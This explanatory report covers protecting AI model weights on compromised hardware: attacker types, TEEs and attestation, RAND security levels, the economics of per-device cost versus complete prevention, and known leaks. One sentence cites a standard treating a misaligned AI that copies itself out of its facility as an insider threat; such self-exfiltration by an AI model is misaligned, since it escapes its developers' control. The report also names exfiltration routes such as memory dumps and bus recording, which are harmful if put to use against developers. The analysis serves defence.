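# Protecting AI model weights on compromised hardware: raising the cost per device or preventing any theft

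## What does it take to protect a model on hardware that an attacker controls?

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which the computer running the model must be able to read. Most work on protecting weights from theft assumes that the defender controls that computer. This assumption fails on compromised hardware, where the attacker owns the machine, has physical access to it, helped make it, or has broken into it.

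Protecting a model on hardware that an attacker controls can mean two things. A developer can try to make each device so expensive to break that an attack does not pay, or try to ensure that the weights never leak from any device. These aims are easy to confuse, but their hardware requirements are very different.

### Weights and their size

A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good, and then they stay fixed. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers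 that sets the order of the operations, and computing power to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without contacting Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. The same is true of stolen weights. RAND reports that by 2024 the weights of at least one model that ranked among the best of its day, and perhaps of a second, had leaked and could not be taken back.

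The size of the file follows from a short calculation:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). They would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common precision, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The real figure is close to 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and K3 uses a 4-bit format. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the K3 files at 1.56 terabytes. Most of the excess over 1.4 terabytes comes from the 8-bit scaling factor that the format adds for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Parts of the model stored at higher precision probably make up the rest.

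One of the largest open models fits on a single 2-terabyte drive, but running it takes more hardware. The NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models), has 80 gigabytes of memory. Twenty of them would barely hold the weights, but a thief can rent accelerators.

### From encrypted storage to arithmetic

A developer can encrypt the file on disk and encrypt it again on its way across a network. In an ordinary server, the weights then take the following path:

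1. The server fetches the encrypted file and obtains the decryption key.
2. The main processor decrypts the weights into the server's main memory.
3. The server copies them over an internal connection, the PCIe bus, into the accelerator's own memory.
4. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces, the accelerator's arithmetic units read weights from that memory and multiply.

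The last step continues for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights load once, at startup, and then stay unchanged in accelerator memory while the chip reads them on every pass. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, which is 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Generating twenty tokens a second for a single user would mean reading about a terabyte of weights every second.

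A chip cannot do useful arithmetic on numbers scrambled by ordinary encryption, so it needs the real values. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's protections, states that code and data must be in plaintext in the accelerator's memory when it processes them. Encrypting the disk and the network protects data at rest and in transit, but an attacker who controls the machine can wait until the data is in use. The attacker does not have to copy a terabyte at that moment, because the encryption key, typically 32 bytes long, is enough to decrypt an encrypted copy of the file.

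Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker can make use of a raw memory dump. Common serving software stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an outsider can work out where each layer begins, its shape and the values it holds. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe bus traffic alone.

Sources disagree about whether newer accelerators encrypt their memory. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations control access to the memory but leave its contents in plaintext, because encryption would slow every read too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100, a Hopper chip, but says the Blackwell B100 encrypts its memory, though no B100 was available to test in that mode. NVIDIA's release notes describe encrypted traffic to memory for one Blackwell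 card, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. That does not settle the question for the data-centre chips, whose memory is inside the package. Memory encryption would make a physical attack harder, but the weights would still be exposed because they must be decrypted before the chip can multiply with them.

### Five ways to lose control of a machine

How much of this path an attacker can reach depends on how the machine came to be compromised.

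The attacker may be a customer who owns the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes developers of closed models running them on customers' own servers and on internet providers' equipment. A phone or car with a model inside poses the same problem on a smaller scale. An owner has administrator rights, physical access and as much time as needed, and can buy more units to practise on. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's design assumes that an attacker can control the startup firmware and operating system, watch and alter traffic between processor and accelerator, load other firmware onto the accelerator, and pull the card out. An owner can do all of this. That leaves only the inside of the chip to rely on, and a determined owner can try to open the chip too.

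A thief or captor holds the same hardware but usually starts from a worse position, because cutting the power soon empties the working memory, leaving only the encrypted file and whatever secrets the chips store permanently. If the device has to ask the developer for its key at every start, the developer can refuse once it learns of the loss. A device that must work without a network, such as one on a military vehicle, has to carry everything it needs to unlock the weights, and a captor can spend months trying to extract it. The capture of a running machine is even worse for the developer, because the readable weights are in its memory.

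An insider, such as a data-centre technician, can touch the machine but has to avoid notice, which rules out most slow or destructive work. The insider can still clip a recording device onto the PCIe bus or the main memory, or plug in something like the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which gives full remote control of a computer. Servers also contain a small second computer for remote maintenance, through which technicians can reach nearly everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that these GPUs, in protected mode, block access from the maintenance computer to a customer's data.

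An attacker who controls the software may be working remotely. On a server without special protection, anyone who takes over the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several virtual ones, can read both main memory and accelerator memory. A remote attacker cannot probe a bus or open a chip, but needs no laboratory, can often use the same attack on every machine with the same flaw, and already has a network connection for taking the weights away. The attacker may not need to start on the machine that runs the model. Jain and colleagues cite an attack, TunnelS, in which a host with no part in running the model extracts accelerator memory while the bus is idle, without interrupting the model's work.

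The fifth attacker altered the hardware during manufacture. A doctored chip or circuit board can behave normally for years while copying whatever passes through it, so what the attacker can steal depends on which part was altered. An attacker at the factory may not even need to alter a chip. According to Gu and colleagues, the factory burns a unique identity key into the silicon of each H100. Someone there who kept a copy of such a key could presumably make a hostile machine pass for a genuine accelerator.

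These positions combine. An intruder can bribe a technician, and a technician with the right cable becomes an intruder.

### Isolation, attestation and tamper protection

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator. The processor encrypts the program's main memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. NVIDIA extends this protection to its accelerators and encrypts the PCIe traffic between them and the processor. A model the size of Kimi K3 runs across many chips, so the links between accelerators also need protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Hopper leaves those links unencrypted when several accelerators work together, while Blackwell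 encrypts them for up to eight. The newer Vera Rubin system protects a full rack of 72 accelerators, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

TEEs mainly protect against intruders and prying administrators. NVIDIA's threat model also covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a recorder to the bus, but excludes sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues explain that these are excluded because opening the package to probe the wiring or memory inside is difficult and will quite likely destroy the chip. That risk should deter an insider with one chance at one server, but it matters much less to an owner with a hundred spares.

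Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which hardware and software it is running. At startup, the device computes a fingerprint of its software and signs it with an attestation key derived from an identity built into its chip. A remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates before trusting the device. A developer can therefore keep the weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to a device that passes this check, a step known as key release. This works only if the attestation key stays secret and the manufacturer is honest.

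Tamper protection guards against people who use tools to get inside a device. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open, a tamper-evident one shows that somebody opened it, and a tamper-responsive one erases its secrets if somebody tries to open it. Bank cards and payment terminals have used such measures for decades. For AI, Gekker and colleagues call for a "secure weight module", specialised tamper-resistant hardware to protect the weights. The module is still a proposal, which the experts they consulted ranked eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

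### The two goals

Smartcard certifiers have long had to separate two costs of breaking a device. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guidance document from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls them identification and exploitation. Identification is the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another device, by a different person who follows the first attacker's written instructions. For AI hardware, we can more plainly call these the discovery cost, *D*, and the per-device extraction cost, *c*. Breaking *n* devices then costs roughly *D* + *n* × *c*.

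The first goal is to keep *c* above some stated amount on every device, even against an attacker who already has full instructions for the attack. A high *D* helps but does not count towards this goal. RAND warns that states build attack tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than the whole programme did. Such an attacker may already have spent *D*. The goal also requires that no two devices share a secret that unlocks both. Under ENISA's scoring, if the first break reveals a master key common to all the cards, exploitation normally scores zero, because the instructions can include the key.

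Each smartcard can hold its own keys, but all servers running the same AI model hold the same weights. An attacker who only wants the weights therefore needs to break just one server, which costs *D* + *c*.

The second goal is therefore complete prevention, meaning that no one ever exfiltrates the weights from any copy to a place the developer does not control. Nobody can promise this literally, but a developer can aim to keep the probability of even one theft, across all copies and over a stated period, below some very small number. Let *p* be the chance that a given server loses the weights in a given year. With *N* servers over *T* years, the chance of at least one theft is at most *N* × *T* × *p*, whether or not the failures are related.

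Suppose a developer runs 1,000 servers for five years and will accept a 1% chance of losing the model. This rule then requires *p* to be at most two in a million. If *p* were one in a thousand and failures were independent, a theft over the five years would be more than 99% likely, even though one in a thousand sounds low for a single server.

How long the protection must last matters as much as the number. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys, which the system cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. Nobody can cancel stolen weights, so their protection has to last as long as the model would be worth stealing.

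Ordinary testing also can't establish a bound this tight. To show from experience alone, with the usual 95% confidence, that *p* is below two in a million, a developer would need about 1.5 million server-years without a theft. It would also have to be sure of noticing every theft, and RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. To make the case for complete prevention, the developer therefore has to explain how the system's design blocks each way of stealing the weights.

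## Who might steal the weights, and how much protection do developers aim for?

The attacks a developer has to block depend on who the attacker is. A foreign intelligence service can place an agent on the developer's staff or tamper with a shipment of chips, which a student with a free weekend can't do. The usual scale for classifying attackers comes from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts. The report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

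### Five attackers and five levels

| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
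| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Each budget covers a single operation. A state attacker also has reusable tools, intercepted communications and legal cover. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment.

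The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the attacker classes unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended the scale to the know-how behind AI models. However, the figures are based on human labour, and AI is making some of that labour cheaper. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an effort to make SL5 achievable, reported in a May talk, *Security*, that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Models have improved a lot since then, so $1 million probably buys a more dangerous operation than it did in 2024.

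Each security level adds measures to the one below. At SL1 a company mostly turns on protections that commercial products already offer, such as multi-factor login. At SL2 it keeps the weights on servers and off staff laptops. By SL3 even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. At SL4 RAND does not rely on software alone for the critical protections, and asks for trusted execution environments and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the company moves the weights to a network with no outside connection, except where it needs them to serve users.

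Higher security levels are meant to stop stronger attackers, but with less certainty. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest states.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If, for illustration, an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop 75% of attempts, four would stop about 94%, and eight about 99.6%. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and a bribed administrator may be able to switch off several at once.

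Nevo and colleagues also estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack, where success means a real step towards the weights. For breaking through physical hardware security, they put the chance at no more than 20% for OC1 to OC3, 20–40% for OC4 and 40–60% for OC5. Their estimates for bribery were much higher, at 60–80% for OC3 and OC4 and over 80% for OC5. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because the bribery figures are for an average technology company with basic defences, whereas the hardware figures are for a target with hardware protection. Still, a state that could do either would probably try bribery first.

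On compromised hardware, the odds of theft depend on how many attempts the attacker gets as well as on the attacker's class. If an OC4 team had a 30% chance of breaking a device and five independent tries, it would succeed at least once 83% of the time. A spy inside a data centre is unlikely to get five tries, but an owner with spare devices could get them.

### What Security Level 5 promises

In 2024 RAND stated that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-founded, published a first draft of what the level would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, uses RAND's definition of the strongest attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

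Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by that attacker. They give no success rate or time period, so the claim falls well short of complete prevention, which needs both. Suppose SL5 had a 90% chance of stopping each such operation, and rival states mounted five while the model was still worth stealing. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. SL5 would have to stop each operation with a probability of 99.8% to reduce that chance to 1%.

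One measure in the draft aims for something closer to complete prevention. It is a physical limit on outbound data that should hold even if everything else fails. But the task force does not claim to have shown that the whole system would hold.

Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That makes strict isolation easier to accept. The SL5 network they describe has no connection to outside networks, so it could not run a public chatbot. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes doing so from purpose-built SL5 sites that only run trained models. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that stays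 fixed.

The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves basic questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Besides the weights, Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research code, the data that goes into models and the models' outputs. They count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider.

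### Four places a model can run

RAND wrote its scale mainly for AI companies guarding their own systems, although one of the five environments it considers is deployment on a customer's premises. Consumer devices and battlefield equipment need separate analysis because the developer hands the hardware to people it cannot supervise.

| Where the model runs | Main attacker | Loss from one theft | Goal that follows |
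|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, car or other consumer device | The owner, a pirate or a rival firm, mostly OC1 to OC3 | A small model that a newer version will soon replace | High cost per device |
| A customer's own servers | The customer, its staff or an intruder, OC3 or OC4 | Anything from a routine product to the developer's best model | High cost per device for routine models, complete prevention for the best |
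| A device that an enemy may capture in war | A military laboratory, OC4 or OC5 | A specialised model, with clues to how to defeat it | Complete prevention for as long as the model is in service |
| A frontier model in the developer's data centre | Everyone up to OC5 | The training investment and control over dangerous abilities | Complete prevention |

Someone attacking a consumer device has almost every physical advantage, and the developer can tolerate this mainly because the model is not very valuable to steal. A model that fits in a phone is far less capable than one that fills a rack of accelerators, and its developer may replace it within a year. Most owners have no interest in extracting it. Those who do can use a free model instead if extraction is too much trouble, so a fairly modest barrier can be enough.

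A company that installs a model on a customer's servers knows who the customer is, can write penalties into the contract and can refuse to do further business. These sanctions help against a bank or a hospital that wants to keep its supplier, but much less against a bribed technician or a foreign intruder, whose theft the customer may never notice. How much protection the model needs then depends on its value. For a routine product, the developer can accept some risk in exchange for the sale. A frontier model is as valuable to a thief on a customer's premises as in the developer's own data centre, and each customer adds another building to guard.

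An enemy that captures a drone or vehicle in war is a strong attacker with physical possession of the hardware and plenty of time. The model inside may be small and cheap to train, but the enemy can study it to find out which objects it recognises and what would fool it. Every other vehicle of the same type probably carries the same weights, so one successful extraction weakens the whole fleet. This suggests that the army should aim to prevent any theft, at least until it replaces the model. If the hardware cannot prevent theft, the army has to assume that the enemy will eventually read whatever the device carries, and choose the model accordingly.

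A developer has the most control in its own data centre, but it also faces the strongest attackers and has the most to lose there. A theft puts its training investment at risk and can release abilities it had deliberately restricted. Thiergart points out that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in how well the developer guarded the weights.

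### The thefts and leaks on record

The few known cases involved much less than a billion-dollar operation. RAND had counted two leaks by 2024. The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance.

In a more recent case, the American start-up Fireworks AI disclosed on 10 November 2026 that intruders had gained access to some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. Fireworks had discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first told customers that it had found no sign of access to their models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders used a breach at an outside cloud supplier to enter Fireworks' development machines and run their own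 jobs there. 林 links the incident to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models. Incomplete weights may be useless to a thief, and access does not prove that anyone copied them. But the intruders reached the weights without touching the hardware, and they returned less than three weeks after Fireworks had begun to contain the first intrusion.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and requires no access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. If distillation copied everything a thief wanted, there would be little point in stealing the weights.

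None of these cases shows a state taking a complete frontier model from a closed developer. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What developers commit to

Anthropic previously committed, in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would have paused if it could not put those measures in place in time.

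In February 2026 Anthropic split this promise into two parts. One part is what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other is what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps this division. Its treatment of weight theft depends on what a model can do:

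- **Help with known biological or chemical weapons.** Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. The matching industry standard asks for a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more dangerous by misusing or stealing the model. On theft, it mentions precautions against "opportunistic" attackers.
- **Help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons.** Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the industry it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.
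- **Automated research.** Anthropic plans "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious projects to find protection against the best-resourced attackers in the world. It again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry.

Anthropic therefore does not unconditionally promise to reach SL4, and SL5 is not among these targets. For known weapons, the standard covers individuals and small teams but not states. For automated research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Yet RAND defines SL4 as stopping most of these states' standard operations, and the definition does not cover their top-priority ones, which would surely include stealing weights that could automate AI research.

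Anthropic would also let developers stop treating an actor as a threat if it had joined a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. This would narrow the gap and make SL4 more reasonable if the strongest states joined and kept their word. No such regime exists today, so the exclusion does not yet remove any of the OC5 attackers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he leads, had put off training its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was meant primarily to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei writes that no incident prompted it, but that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security for this model than it had at the time. The company accepted the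 delay even though, he writes, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is enough to cut the number of people with access or close known gaps, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators need years of development.

OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind and several Anthropic staff contributed to the SL5 draft. The task force notes that contributing does not imply endorsement, so their involvement does not commit any of these companies to SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from her contacts with the companies that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were well behind. By that estimate, which is now a year and a half old, most of the industry was two or more levels below the protection needed against a top-priority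 state operation.

### Can anyone stop a top state?

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an operation in OC5, the top attacker category.

Pessimists start from the fact that a model in use has to stay readable inside thousands of chips that people install, repair and write software for. A state can spend years trying to get in through the staff, the suppliers, the software and the building in turn, and it only has to succeed once.

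Sceptics add that companies will not accept the measures that might work. Full isolation from outside networks slows everyone down, and hardly any company can build its own supply chain. A company is likely to adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. Thiergart, who thinks SL5 is worth attempting, describes many of the same obstacles. She considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and says that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. She adds that frontier engineers do not want to move to a data centre in the desert.

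Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts much of this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He concedes that attackers have the advantage and that the security measures companies think they can afford will not stop the most sophisticated states. He writes that a company that slowed its research by half for security would be in an untenable position against its competitors. He also expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because an employee can memorize one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

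Weights are different, he argues, because they are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and even most researchers only need to send inputs to a model and receive outputs. A developer can therefore let that traffic through while limiting how fast other data can leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support this contrast, noting that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas its insights are spread across code, documents and conversations.

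Brundage also points out that security sometimes succeeds. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, although the people who guard such weapons must also keep them ready for use. The private keys that secure websites rely on would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of protecting weights in a similar way, but only for the few models that need it.

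The comparison with keys only partly supports his case. A key is small enough to stay inside a sealed device, and the most valuable keys are used very little. A frontier model needs many accelerators that continuously read its weights, so far more hardware has to be protected. The weights are harder to smuggle out because they are so large, which is the stronger part of his argument. How much this helps depends on whether the limits on outgoing data still hold once an attacker is inside.

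Brundage also describes success in two different ways. In one passage he wants very high confidence that weights will not leave the data centre unless several parties approve. In another he wants theft to cost much more than building an equivalent model. This second target rises with the cost of training. If a model cost $5 billion to recreate, a successful theft costing $1 billion would be far cheaper. A state that could not buy enough chips to train the model might pay even more to steal it, provided it had enough chips to run the copy.

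Some of the disagreement is about the attacker. A state could plausibly spend a billion dollars on one of its most important cyber operations of the year. A government that believed its survival depended on a rival's model could spend much more and take risks that spies normally avoid. Nevo and colleagues estimated that, at an average technology company, an OC5 armed break-in would have a 60–80% chance of success and a military takeover 20–40%. No combination of chips and software can determine the outcome of such a conflict. Some strategists would therefore leave the superpowers to deter one another and rely on information security mainly to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

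The optimists have the stronger case when the attacker is an ordinary state operation, because it has a limited budget and other targets to choose from. Neither side can point to a decisive test when the operation is a top priority for the state. Brundage suggests having well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in. These exercises would expose weak systems quickly, but showing with 95% confidence that a defence stops 99.8% of top-priority operations would take about 1,500 independent exercises without a successful break-in, and each could cost up to a billion dollars.

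## When is a high cost per device enough, and when does one theft undo it?

Most hardware makers do not need to be certain that no device will be broken. If breaking a device costs more than it earns the attacker, few people will try, and the maker can tolerate those who do. Whether model weights can be protected this way depends on how the attacker's gain grows with the number of broken devices.

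### A pirate and a thief

Breaking *n* devices costs *D* + *n* × *c*, where *D* is the discovery cost and *c* the per-device extraction cost. Take a pirate who earns a fixed amount *v* from each device, perhaps by unlocking a paid feature in other people's cars. The pirate's profit is

*n* × (*v* − *c*) − *D*

If *c* is greater than *v*, every extra device adds to the loss, so the attack doesn't pay at any scale, even if someone else has already spent *D* and published the method. If *c* is less than *v*, the pirate breaks even after *D* ÷ (*v* − *c*) devices.

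A thief who wants the weights gets their full value, *V*, from the first device and nothing more from the second. The theft is therefore profitable whenever *V* is greater than *D* + *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is $5 million, *c* is $50,000, *v* is $30,000 and *V* is $1 billion. A pirate who broke 1,000 devices would spend $55 million to earn $30 million. The thief, who needs to break only one, would spend $5.05 million to gain $1 billion.

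Suppose the developer then makes each device ten times as expensive to break, raising *c* to $500,000. The pirate's total cost for the same 1,000 devices rises to $505 million, and the thief's rises to $5.5 million. To deter the thief by raising *c* alone, the developer would need to bring it to $995 million, almost 20,000 times its original value.

An attack that often fails also hurts the pirate more than the thief. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the success rate among the factors that decide whether an attack can spread to many devices. If nine attempts in ten destroy the device, each success costs the pirate ten times as much on average. A thief with 30 devices would still have a 96% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts fail independently. At the original $50,000 each, all 30 attempts would cost $1.5 million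 on top of *D*.

Raising *D* would do more against the thief, but *D* is hard for a developer to control, and it is falling for attacks that use software flaws. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Opening a chip still takes a laboratory, but a device that relies partly on software for protection may have a much lower *D* than its maker assumed a few years ago.

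### Two smartcards with the same score

Smartcard certification measures the same two costs in points instead of money. Under ENISA's guidance, an evaluator scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, devices and equipment that an attack needs. The evaluator does this once for identification (*D*) and once for exploitation (*c*), then adds the two scores. A card that reaches 31 points gets the highest resistance rating.

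The rating is a sum, so it does not show which of the two costs is high. The cards below are hypothetical, but the points come from ENISA's scale. Both attacks need fewer than ten cards, which adds no points to either rating.

| | Card A, identification | Card A, exploitation | Card B, identification | Card B, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
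| Expertise | Several kinds of expert: 7 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Equipment | Several custom-built tools: 7 | Standard: 2 | Custom-built: 5 | Custom-built: 6 |
| Unlocked test samples | Restricted: 2 | Not applicable | None: 0 | Not applicable |
| **Total** | **25** | **6** | **15** | **16** |

Both cards score 31. Card A is very hard to break the first time, but afterwards a layman with ordinary equipment can repeat the attack within a week. Card B takes an expert several weeks every time. A bank that gives each customer's card its own keys should prefer card B.

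If every card also holds a master key for the whole system, exploitation scores zero and card A falls to 25 points, a "moderate" rating. Card B, which had been the better card for the bank, is now the worse one, with 15 points and no rating.

Model weights are like the master key, so a certificate that reports only the total could mislead a developer who wanted to store them on a certified device. ENISA's method also assumes that the first attacker shares full instructions with others. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminals may keep their methods to themselves. That secrecy protects a bank's other customers, but it doesn't help a developer whose weights have already been stolen.

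### Ten thousand devices, one secret

Some attackers do not compare costs with gains at all, so the developer also has to look at the probability of a theft. Let *p* now be the chance that one device gives up the weights at any time during the protected period. If *N* devices fail independently, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 10,000 devices, a *p* of one in a thousand makes theft practically certain. At one in ten thousand the chance is 63%, and at one in a hundred thousand it is still almost 10%. The developer has to reduce *p* to about one in a million to bring the chance of theft down to 1%.

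Devices of the same type do not fail independently, though. They share a chip design, startup software and often a factory. Let *s* be the chance that someone finds a flaw common to all of them. The total risk is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]

where *p* now covers only the failures peculiar to one device. If *s* is 2% and *p* is one in a million, the total risk is about 3%. Making each device ten times harder to break individually lowers this only to 2.1%. Below that, the developer has to work on the shared design, or use several different designs, which brings its own trouble because a thief can then choose the weakest.

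A developer can also overestimate the risk. In this example, each device has a slightly over 2% chance of failing, counting the shared flaw. A developer who put 2% into the simple formula would conclude that theft was certain, when its actual probability is 3%. Shared and individual failures therefore need separate estimates, and the shared ones are much harder to estimate because testing more copies of the same device reveals little about them.

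Shared flaws can also defeat protection that relies only on the cost per device. Suppose a shared flaw lets the pirate unlock each device for $500 instead of $50,000. With *v* still at $30,000, the pirate recovers the $5 million spent finding the flaw after 170 devices and profits on each one after that.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to control the use of AI chips, Ansari (2026) considers backdoors a more serious danger from states than laboratory attacks. A laboratory attack opens one chip at a time, but a backdoor that an agent inserts during design, packaging or manufacture affects a whole production run.

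### Licences for chips

Much of the recent work on tamper-resistant AI hardware is meant to restrict what powerful chips can do, rather than to protect weights. Governments may want such restrictions to enforce a treaty on AI development, for instance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. A broader proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would add a small processor that checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering.

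Someone evading such rules usually needs many chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 accelerators, so freeing just one would be nearly useless. Petrie and Aarne say that evading licences would require compromising thousands or millions of accelerators, while stealing sensitive data might require only one.

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes a case in between. A few compromised chips would be enough to break a rule about how people may run or fine-tune a finished model, though breaking it on a large scale would take more. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so raising the cost per device protects rules on deployment less well than rules on training, even though the mechanism on the chip may be the same.

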